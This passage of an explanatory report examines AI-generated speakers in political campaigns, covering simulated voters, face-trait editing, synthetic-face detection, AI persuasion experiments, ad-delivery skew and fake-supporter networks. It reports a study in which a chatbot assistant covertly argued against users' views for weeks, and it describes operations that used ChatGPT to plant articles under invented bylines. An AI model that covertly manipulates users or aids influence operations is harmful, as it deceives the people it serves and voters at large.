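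Asking more simulated voters doesn't solve this problem. A larger sample of real people reduces error because each person's quirks are partly independent of everyone else's. Ten thousand voters simulated by one language model share that model's errors, so beyond a certain point, adding more only gives the campaign a more precise estimate of the model's average answer.

The 0.3 is only an assumption. To find the real figure for messengers, someone would have to show simulated voters a set of ads whose effects on real people are already known and compare the rankings. Researchers are building more elaborate simulations that could eventually be tested this way. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) builds on a Facebook experiment with 61 million people. It combines census data, a real Twitter network and several language models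 to study how messages that encourage voting spread between friends. But a simulation that predicts turnout may be no good at predicting which speaker will persuade voters.

Some reported survey results already come partly or entirely from language models. According to Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses but did not mention that these "people" were language models run by a company called Aaru. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a survey of 373 real respondents. A campaign that buys such research may not know how much of its feedback came from voters.

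Simulations are also easy to repeat. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction keeps commissioning simulations until one supports the option it already wanted. The cost of paying respondents discourages this in real tests, but a strategist who favours a particular speaker could run a simulated test 20 times in an afternoon and show colleagues only the most favourable result.

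## Experiments with AI-made faces and speakers

Image generators let researchers change a speaker's appearance without changing the rest of an advertisement. Psychologists have also worked out how to control these changes so that a face looks slightly more trustworthy or intelligent.

### How software learns what makes a face look trustworthy

The technique comes from Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*. They started with StyleGAN2, a program trained on 70,000 photographs to generate realistic faces of people who do not exist. It represents each face as a list of 512 numbers. A small change to the list produces a small change in the face, though the numbers do not correspond neatly to features such as noses or mouths.

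The researchers generated 1,004 faces and paid 4,157 people online to rate them. At least 30 people scored each face on each of 34 traits, including age, trustworthiness, smartness and how electable the person looked. For each trait, the researchers then calculated which weights best predicted a face's average rating from its list of numbers:

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*z*₅₁₂

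The *z*s are the numbers that describe the face, and the *w*s are the weights, which are the same for every face. If a face had only two numbers, 1 and 2, *w*₀ was 50, and the weights for trustworthiness were 3 and −1, the predicted rating would be 50 + 3 − 2 = 51. Adding half of each weight to the matching number changes the numbers to 2.5 and 1.5 and raises the predicted rating to 56. The generator can then turn the new numbers into a picture of a face that should resemble the first but look more trustworthy. The same method works on a photograph of a real person once the software has converted it into a list of numbers.

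For most traits, the predictions accounted for between half and four-fifths of the variation in average ratings. No model could account for all of it, because raters disagree with one another. Peterson and colleagues then altered 50 generated faces and 50 photographs of real people to make each look higher or lower on one of ten traits, and had about 1,000 new participants rate the results. The ratings moved in the intended direction in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was an attempt to make real people look more familiar.

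The scales reproduce the raters' stereotypes. For example, making a face look smarter sometimes added glasses. About 70 percent of the raters were White, nearly all were American, and StyleGAN2 generated too few Black faces, so the scales mostly describe how White Americans react to strangers. *Face evaluation*, by researchers who developed earlier models of this kind, argues that complex judgements depend on the rater as well as the face, and calls for models of individual raters. *Deep tensor factorization models of first impressions* (2022) moves toward this by using raters' demographic details in its predictions. A campaign could in principle use such a model to adjust a speaker for each audience.

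Electability is the trait of most interest to a campaign, but it was not among the ten traits, out of 34, that Peterson and colleagues checked by altering faces. Ratings of electability had almost no relation to ratings of attractiveness (a correlation of 0.05), which is odd given how often good-looking candidates win. The generated faces included children, which may have distorted the ratings. Even a reliable scale would only measure which faces strangers say look electable, and those may not be the faces that win votes.

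### Telling generated faces from photographs

An invented speaker is more useful to a campaign if viewers believe the face is real. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people could spot faces made with StyleGAN2. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, 315 participants sorted faces into real and synthetic and got 48 percent right, about the same as guessing. Another 219 people who received training and feedback got only 59 percent right.

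A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from one to seven. The synthetic faces scored slightly higher, averaging 4.82 to the real faces' 4.48, Scientific American reported. Nightingale told the magazine that the researchers had expected the opposite. Smiling does not explain the gap, since more of the real faces were smiling (65.5 percent, compared with 58.8 percent of the synthetic ones). Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces are closer to an average face, which people find more trustworthy.

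Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalyzed the same data by the race of the face. Participants had judged White AI faces to be human 69.5 percent of the time, but photographs of real White people only 52.2 percent of the time. There was no such gap for faces of other races. Miller and colleagues repeated the test on 124 White Americans, using only White faces, and found similar rates of 65.9 and 51.1 percent. They attribute the gap to StyleGAN2 producing especially typical White faces, because about 69 percent of its training photographs showed White people. Participants who made the most mistakes about AI faces also tended to be the most confident.

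Users could not tell StyleGAN2 what kind of face to generate, so someone who wanted a Black woman of fifty against a grey wall had to keep generating faces until one turned up. Newer generators work from a description or an example, which lets researchers match invented people to real ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 96 photographs and asked it to create a new, fictional person for each one, with the same sex, ethnicity and background. They then adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of the generated images to match the originals.

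The 110 participants in an experiment by Kramer and colleagues recognised only 20 percent of the synthetic images as synthetic, but 62 percent of the real photographs as real. Three-quarters of the photographs showed Black, East Asian or South Asian people, so unusually convincing White faces cannot account for the result. In a further experiment, the team had ChatGPT make new images of famous people, mostly Hollywood actors, and concluded that viewers could not tell these from photographs either. Viewers already know what a famous face should look like, so this finding is relevant to altered images of politicians as well as to invented speakers.

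### Attractive by default

People who ask an image generator for a face usually get a good-looking one, even if they never mention looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave the same plain requests to 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. A typical request named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, such as a Nigerian female doctor or a German male cook. The only other instruction was that the person face the camera. Five images for each combination of 14 groups, two sexes and eight occupations made 1,120 images per generator. Requests that left out one or more of these details brought the total across all generators to 51,300 faces.

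Alvero and colleagues compared these faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that predict how attractive a face will seem to people. On average, the generated faces scored 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations higher. Because the two main programs' scores agree only moderately with human judgement, 550 American adults also rated 1,374 of the images on a scale from one to seven. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

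Newer versions of some generators seem to flatter people less on the automated scores, but the human ratings do not support this. People rated OpenAI's faces above photographs by 2.06 points in one release and 1.81 in a later one, only a slight drop, and Midjourney's lead grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points over three releases. Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with 14,917 photographs of professional fashion models. The average fashion model scored higher on the two main automated measures, but 37 percent of the faces requested as female scored above the median fashion model.

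Generated faces are probably better-looking partly because developers tune their generators toward images that users like, although Alvero and colleagues could not isolate the cause. A campaign that asks a generator for a nurse will tend to get a better-looking one than it would by photographing nurses at random. The practical advantage is smaller than that, because a campaign filming real people would choose a presentable nurse and light her well. Its opponents can also use the same generators.

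White faces had the highest average attractiveness score across all the generators and automated measures. They ranked first on one measure and Korean faces ranked first on another, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last. On both main measures, every generator's White faces scored higher than its Black and Nigerian faces.

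The automated measures might themselves favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. White people scored higher than Black people by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations on the two main measures, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 among generated faces. The generators therefore roughly doubled a gap that comes partly from the measures themselves. After controlling for age, skin lightness, hair, makeup and other features, 77 and 99 percent of the White–Black gap remained on those measures. The gap on the third measure disappeared, but this result is hard to interpret because the same program produced both that score and many of the features.

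Human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs in all six broad racial groups. A campaign that invents a Black speaker can therefore also expect a flattering picture, though the automated measures show a weaker effect than for a White speaker.

### Real people seen afterwards

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces affect decisions. They asked 570 American adults to evaluate invented applications for a customer service job. One group saw eight applications with ordinary photographs, a second saw the same eight with retouched versions of those photographs, and a third saw them with AI-made faces. Mixed in with these were 12 applications with photographs of real people, which were the same for all three groups.

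The researchers deliberately chose very attractive AI faces. Earlier raters had scored these faces 5.75 out of seven for attractiveness and the ordinary photographs 2.99. The table compares the results with those of the group that saw only ordinary photographs.

| | Applicants with AI-made faces | Real applicants, judged by people who also saw the AI-made faces |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability rating | +0.16 | −0.15 |
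| Trustworthiness rating | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Share invited to interview | +2.3 percentage points | −4.9 percentage points |

The gains in the first column are small. Faces that were nearly three points more attractive raised trust by little more than a tenth of a point, and the rise in interviews could easily be due to chance. Most generators produce faces with a smaller advantage over photographs than these hand-picked ones had, so an ordinary generated speaker would probably gain even less.

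The real applicants lost about as much as the AI-made ones gained. Retouching had no such effect, but it was mild, and the AI-made faces also differed from the ordinary ones in polish and racial mix. The experiment therefore cannot show whether beauty or something else about the images caused the drop. It also covered only one job and one session.

If the same thing happens in politics, an advertisement in which striking AI-made supporters introduce a real candidate could make the candidate look worse. Letting the invented speaker deliver the message alone would be safer. Both are guesses, because the participants judged job applicants and had no party loyalty or voting record to go by.

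### Does a better-liked face persuade?

A campaign gains from a trustworthy-looking speaker only if people act on that impression. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, chose a simple task to test this. They used deepfake software to animate computer-generated faces, which earlier researchers had designed to look very trustworthy or very untrustworthy, so that the faces appeared to speak. In a first experiment, 100 people watched such videos, and the faces designed to look trustworthy still received higher trustworthiness ratings.

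In the second experiment, 199 people judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right while one of the animated faces advised "left" or "right". When the direction was hard to see, the advice was correct 78 percent of the time. Participants did not follow the trustworthy faces more often than the others, contrary to what Van der Biest and colleagues had expected. They decided faster and felt more confident when they agreed with the advice, whichever face gave it.

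Judging dots differs greatly from choosing a candidate because the dots have a right answer that participants could look for themselves. Earlier experiments that the researchers cite found that people invest more money with trustworthy-looking partners and follow their advice more often when the choice is a matter of preference, which is closer to voting. On the other hand, the trustworthy-looking advisers in the dot task were no more accurate than the others, so participants had good reason to ignore their faces. This is consistent with the experiments in which voters relied less on looks once they had facts about the candidates.

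None of these experiments used a model to adjust a face to win votes and then measured votes. The face-blending experiments by Bailenson and colleagues came closest. Their participants chose between candidates with altered faces, but the researchers had no model of which faces win votes.

The missing experiment would be expensive because it would need so many participants. A campaign or researcher would generate a speaker, adjust the face along a learned scale, give every version the same script and voice, and compare how viewers said they would vote, ideally also checking whether they turned out. If viewers were only asked afterward which of two candidates they would vote for, the experiment would need roughly 150,000 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point between the best version and the original. Also asking them before they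 watched could cut this to tens of thousands.

### Changing only the speaker's identity

The same kind of experiment could vary a generated speaker's sex, race, age or party, and have another group watch a filmed human deliver the script. The strongest experiments on AI persuasion have no visible speaker, so they do not make these comparisons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that most evaluations of AI persuasion, including their own, use text.

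In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) had one language model argue for or against a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras, and recorded how often a second model changed its position. They wrote the opening arguments in advance and varied only the persuader's stated sex or race, so any difference had to come from that description.

OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its position in 66.4 percent of cases when the persuader was labeled White, a rate at least 9.9 percentage points lower than for any other race. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its position least often when the persuader was labeled a man. When both models had an assigned identity, they agreed more readily with a persuader of the same sex or race.

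These results describe the models and should not guide a campaign's choice of speaker. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found little sign that people favour speakers like themselves, so a campaign that asked simulated voters to pick a spokesperson could see a preference that real voters do not share. It could also avoid White men because of a quirk in the models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have different biases.

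### How much AI persuades in text

Chatbot conversations give a rough upper limit on how persuasive an AI-made speaker might be. A chatbot can answer a person's own objections and often holds their attention for several minutes, which a speaker in a thirty-second video cannot do. The limit is only rough because video adds a face and a voice, which could make the message more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41 percent) more than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points. That is far more than a typical campaign ad does, but the participants were paid to read the message and had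 no settled loyalty on many of the issues. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers also tested tailoring the argument to the listener. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Others were trained on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence did much more, raising the persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, though the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

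This is discouraging for a campaign that hopes to win votes by giving each group its own speaker. If tailoring the whole argument to a person's opinions and background adds less than half a point in a long conversation, tailoring the speaker's face in a short video is unlikely to add much more. The comparison is loose, however, because viewers may react to a face without thinking and to an argument only after some thought.

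A 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how much the identity and skill of an unseen persuader matter. AI systems and several kinds of people, including experts, argued for the same British policies in text chats. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
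|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win a £1,000 bonus. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

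That limit would apply to a synthetic spokesperson too. It can't talk much faster than a person, and thirty seconds of ordinary speech is about 75 words. A short advertisement therefore removes most of any advantage AI has in persuading people with large amounts of information. AI could still write a better script or produce a hundred versions of it, but the speaker would have to persuade people in other ways.

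Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to discuss a cause with an AI and then invited them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

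The researchers compared only 15 combinations of model and approach in the first study and eight approaches in the second, so they could have missed a modest relationship between opinions and behaviour. Still, a campaign that picks the face rated most trustworthy assumes that impressions are linked to behaviour, and the studies found no such link even for opinions. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mostly among those who already did. The speaker who persuades doubters may therefore not be the one who gets supporters to vote.

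All these participants had agreed to talk to a persuasive chatbot for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

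The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation 21 in 100.

The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60 percent. Over the eight weeks, users whose assistant argued for basic income averaged three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose assistant argued against it averaged fewer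 than two.

A platform can show an advertiser's video to people whether or not they have raised the subject. But a viewer can scroll past within a second, before hearing the argument or having much time to notice the face.

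## What has been observed in use: ad delivery and AI-made supporters

A platform's ad delivery system takes the picture in a paid ad into account when it chooses who will see the ad. The speaker's face can therefore affect a campaign's results by changing who is shown the ad.

### How the face changes the audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults in one state, but the budget rarely stretches to everyone in it. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

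total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. The ad with the highest total value appears. Suppose a campaign bids 50 cents for a click on an ad with a young nurse, and the software predicts a 2 percent chance that a retired man will click and a 1 percent chance that a student will. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad's total value is one cent in the auction for the retired man and half a cent in the auction for the student. If a rival ad is worth 0.8 cents in both auctions, the retired man sees the nurse ad and the student sees the rival ad, although the campaign wanted to reach them both.

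Researchers test whether the picture alone changes who sees an ad by buying ads themselves. They run two ads at the same time with the same text, link, budget and target audience, and change only the picture. Both ads face the same competition, so if their audiences differ by more than chance, the picture must be the reason. Facebook tells advertisers the age and sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so researchers use voter records, which list race in some American states. They target the ad at Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, then use Facebook's report on viewers' locations to estimate how many belonged to each group.

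For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on ads. With identical targeting, an ad about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 percent men, and one about cosmetics could reach an audience that was over 90 percent women. The picture itself had a large influence on who saw an ad. An ad with a headline and text meant to interest men but a picture meant to interest women reached as many women as an ad designed entirely for women.

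To test whether the software was only learning from viewers, for example by showing the cosmetics ad to more women after women clicked on it, the researchers made some pictures more than 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image file still contained the picture. The audiences still differed depending on which picture was hidden. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the pictures itself.

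The same researchers also ran job ads. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. But those ads differed in their text as well as their pictures. Kaplan and colleagues (2022) kept the job the same and varied the apparent race, sex or age of the person pictured. The audience for a lumber ad was 55 percent Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28 percent Black when it showed a white man.

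Kaplan and colleagues used both stock photographs and AI-generated faces. The AI-generated faces let them change a person's apparent race or age while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. Ads tended to reach people who resembled the person pictured, though not always. For example, pictures of younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova argue that choosing a picture of a man is almost the same as targeting men. They searched Facebook's public library of ads and found employers that ran many campaigns showing people of only one sex. They also mention a legal complaint about an ad for truck drivers in North Carolina whose audience was only 5 percent women. The complaint doesn't show how much of that was due to the picture.

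### Political ads and what platforms have changed

Political content also affects who sees an ad. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent about $13,700 on ads that used material from real campaigns, and aimed them at the same registered voters. Democrats made up more than 65 percent of the audience for Democratic ads and less than 40 percent of the audience for Republican ones. They made up 47 percent of the audience for neutral ads that ran at the same time.

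Facebook also charged more to show a candidate's ad to users on the other side. Among users it had classed as conservative, 1,000 showings cost $15.39 for a Bernie Sanders ad and $10.98 for a Donald Trump ad. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 of these users and the Trump ad reached 7,588. The pattern was reversed among liberal users. The researchers then ran ads that looked neutral to viewers but that Facebook's software treated as linking to a candidate's website, and found similar differences in audience and price.

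The skew disappeared when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, which surprised them. They varied the politics of the ads rather than the speaker's face, so they did not measure how much a face alone would shift a political audience. Some effect is reasonable to expect, given the results for the lumber ads, but the audits of faces covered jobs and other ordinary subjects, and the political audit is seven years old.

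Since then, platforms have made changes that mostly concern other kinds of advertising. In 2019, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting job ads by age, sex or zip code. Its parent company, Meta, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice to correct the delivery of housing ads as well. The resulting software periodically compares the people who have seen an ad with the people the advertiser targeted. If, for example, women make up half the target audience but only a third of the viewers, the software adjusts the ad's value in later auctions.

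*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that this system now covers housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers outside those categories, including election advertisers, can opt in, but doing so raises their costs considerably without giving them much more control.

Corpus and Koenecke also found skew when they worked with a state agency whose Google ads offered help to people starting businesses. The ads kept going disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. They reduced the skew by splitting the budget between campaigns and targeting by sex, while still including users whose sex Google had not inferred. A political campaign could do something similar where a platform allows it, but it would first have to notice the skew. Facebook's reports do not list viewers' race or party, so a campaign could pick a speaker to win over sceptics without realising that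 the ad was mostly reaching supporters.

Skewed delivery also makes it harder to compare speakers using live ads. Suppose older viewers click on a certain ad 4 percent of the time and younger viewers 1 percent, whoever is speaking. If the platform shows one speaker to an audience that is 70 percent older people, her ad gets a click rate of 3.1 percent. If it shows another speaker to an audience that is 30 percent older people, his gets 1.9 percent. The campaign would conclude that she is a much better speaker, although the two are equally good. The survey tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed avoid this problem by assigning ads to participants at random.

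### The pro-Trump avatars

The AI-generated Trump supporters of 2026 appeared in ordinary posts rather than paid ads. A platform's recommendation software determines who sees such posts, and the ad audits did not cover that software. The New York Times began tracking the avatars in January and found at least 304 TikTok accounts that shared them. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. An analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine on YouTube.

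Many of the accounts used the same words with different faces. A blonde at a racetrack told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had just made a friend. A brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court said the same thing, and all three videos had the same awkward caption. Some characters also appeared on several accounts, including a blonde in braids on a farm, a woman in a wheelchair, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. Most of the accounts claimed to be from an American state but used stilted English, and at least 13 had the same ungrammatical sentence in their profiles.

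One account changed its avatar six times over 37 videos. Another began on January 15 with two videos in which a platinum blonde spoke with a heavy foreign accent. By the next day, she had an American accent. This second account gained more than 51,000 followers, and President Trump reposted a video in which the woman made unfounded claims about California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

Some posts from the network had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated the numbers. The accounts the Times reviewed did not identify their speakers as AI-generated, and researchers who read the comments thought many users believed the speakers were real.

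At $1 to $3 a post, the 37 videos from the changing brunette would have cost between $37 and $111. If all 304 accounts had posted as often, the whole network's videos would have cost roughly $11,000 to $34,000, not counting the work of running the accounts. A small business, or one enthusiast with savings, could afford that, so the size of the network is weak evidence of who was behind it.

The AI-made supporters tended to be good-looking, which may partly reflect how image generators draw people by default. They also fitted particular types, such as the blonde women in swimsuits or military fatigues and the young people dressed as immigration agents described in The Star's *Fervent and fake*. One Instagram account with a lifelike female soldier, who posed beside Trump, gained nearly a million followers before it was suspended.

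### Audience testing, false consensus or spam

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab, told the Times that some accounts might be making tiny changes to their avatars to target particular audiences. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought the sheer number of videos was meant to create a false sense of majority opinion. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded instead that spammers were trying to attract engagement. It said it was removing the accounts.

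Daniel Schiff, the Purdue lab's other co-director, also suspects a commercial motive behind the avatars. He told AFP that many of these influencers use politics "as a means rather than an end". One influencer's profile linked to a website that sold MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500.

These explanations can overlap. A spammer who earns money from followers has good reason to try several faces and keep the most popular one, as a campaign would. Hundreds of invented supporters can also make a movement look bigger than it is, even if their owner only wants to sell prints. TikTok's finding is about who ran the accounts and why, so it doesn't rule out testing or a false impression of consensus.

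The strongest evidence of the account owners' motive would be financial. If a party, a government or a political consultant had paid for the accounts, TikTok's spam explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. If the owners had mainly earned money from merchandise, advertising or selling accounts with many followers, TikTok would be right. Its conclusion should be taken seriously because it can see which devices and internet connections the accounts used. But the company had an interest in reporting ordinary spam on its service rather than a covert political operation before an election.

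The videos could provide some evidence of whether an operator was testing faces. In a well-run test, the operator would post the same script with different faces at about the same time, then make more videos with the most successful face. Changing one avatar six times in 37 videos is a poor test because it leaves only five or six videos for each version, and a single video's views depend heavily on luck. The changes may have been accidental, since someone who generates a new video each day from a similar description may get a slightly different woman each time.

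An operator trying to affect the midterms would also have cared where the viewers lived, because votes in a safe district change little, while a spammer would have been happy with viewers anywhere. It would therefore help to know whether the accounts focused on competitive states, and whether they went quiet after the election or moved on to another subject that attracted followers.

The Republican National Committee told the Times that it had nothing to do with the accounts. But there is a commercial market for this kind of work. Doublespeed, the start-up whose co-founder estimated the cost per post, said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had asked for its services. It turned them down, but the co-founder said many other companies were accepting such contracts.

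Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar network on the left. The Star mentions AI accounts that opposed Trump, but its example is a Facebook page that showed him riding a tricycle down a rubbish-strewn street. The page mocked Trump but did not invent people who disliked him.

### Invented voters in other countries

At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Poland had asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok over AI-generated videos in which young women urged the country to leave the European Union. A Polish government spokesman called the videos Russian disinformation and said the text contained Russian sentence structures. Those structures are a reason for suspicion but not proof, since a Polish spammer using a poor translation tool could have produced them. Whoever made the videos chose speakers who do not fit the usual picture of a Eurosceptic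 as an older man.

Invented voters played a larger part in the campaign for Bangladesh's February 2026 election. In June 2025, Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, documented dozens of AI-generated videos of ordinary people explaining how they would vote. Many of the videos promoted Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party. They often looked like street interviews with people such as labourers or street vendors. A viewer might take such a video as evidence of what people in the neighbourhood think, which a politician's speech could not provide.

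In the Philippines that same month, Senator Ronald dela Rosa shared a video in which AI-generated students objected to the impeachment of his political ally, Vice President Sara Duterte. When people pointed out that the students were AI-generated, dela Rosa defended the opinions expressed in the video. But the choice of students also mattered, because their youth suggested that even people with little stake in party politics saw the impeachment as unfair.

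Less detail is available about who appeared in AI-made material during Japan's 2026 lower house election. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that fake AI videos and messages spread on social media around the election. It cites a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan in which 51.5 percent of respondents believed such fake news. The figure does not show that respondents changed their votes or that an invented speaker made the content more believable.

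The people who chose the speakers in Poland, Bangladesh and the Philippines seem to have assumed that audiences would respond to a certain type of person. The experiments on shared age, sex and race and the campaigns' own ad tests give that assumption little support. But the street interviews, unlike a testimonial in a labelled ad, present several invented people as a sample of public opinion, and few of the experiments have tested whether that changes votes.

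### Invented reporters and paid influencers

An invented reporter can gain credibility from a publication. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI described an operation by Iranian operatives that it named "Bogus Bylines". The operatives invented seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). The network became more active after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026.

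An article by an Iranian official would probably have met the same resistance as *Pravda* did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. A Western byline removed that reason for distrust, and publication by a real outlet suggested that an editor had checked the work. The reporters had to convince a handful of editors before they could reach any readers. They often succeeded with editors, who published nearly 100 articles, but the number of articles doesn't measure how readers responded.

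OpenAI's report also described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", that set up a fake Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Its employees were real people who did not know they were working for a Russian operation. A real employee can attend a meeting, answer the phone and talk about their own career, all of which are hard to fake with an invented researcher.

American prosecutors described a similar approach to influencers in September 2024, when they charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. They alleged that the two had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which hired established American commentators to make videos. The operation hid the source of the money by presenting the funder as a fictitious European investor called Eduard Grigoriann. The indictment did not accuse the commentators of any crime, and several said they were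 victims of the scheme.

According to the indictment, one commentator's contract offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, or more than $20,000 a video. A pro-Trump avatar costs a few dollars. Much of the difference pays for an audience that already follows the commentator and has had years to decide whether to trust them. An avatar starts with no audience and may never attract one. The operation showed the public real people and used an invented person as the investor, a role in which he had to convince only the people receiving his money.

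### Campaign ads mostly show opponents

Most of the AI-made campaign ads that journalists described in the 2026 midterms showed real politicians, although invented supporters have attracted a lot of attention. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, counted ads that used AI at three points in the campaign. The figures come from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), its September release, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

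| Time of count | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

By the end of the 2026 midterm campaign, spending to promote AI-generated ads had reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies about $60,000 for 2024. Some of the growth may come from people looking for such ads more carefully than they did two years earlier. The $187 million is less than 2 percent of the more than $10 billion that the midterm campaigns spent on advertising.

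Advertisers had spent an average of about $600,000 per ad by May, $490,000 by September and $620,000 by October. Almost all of that must have gone on airtime, because generating a video costs little. If campaigns had mainly been using AI to produce and test many different speakers, the number of ads would probably have grown much faster than the spending, but the two grew at about the same rate between May and October. However, the count would miss versions that campaigns tested privately and never broadcast.

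Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count, and Deck reported that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 percent by November. Wesleyan Media Project found that 69 percent of the ads in the September count carried no notice that they used AI. Walker wrote in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. According to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), Republicans used AI to show their opponents alongside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are unpopular with many of the voters they wanted to reach.

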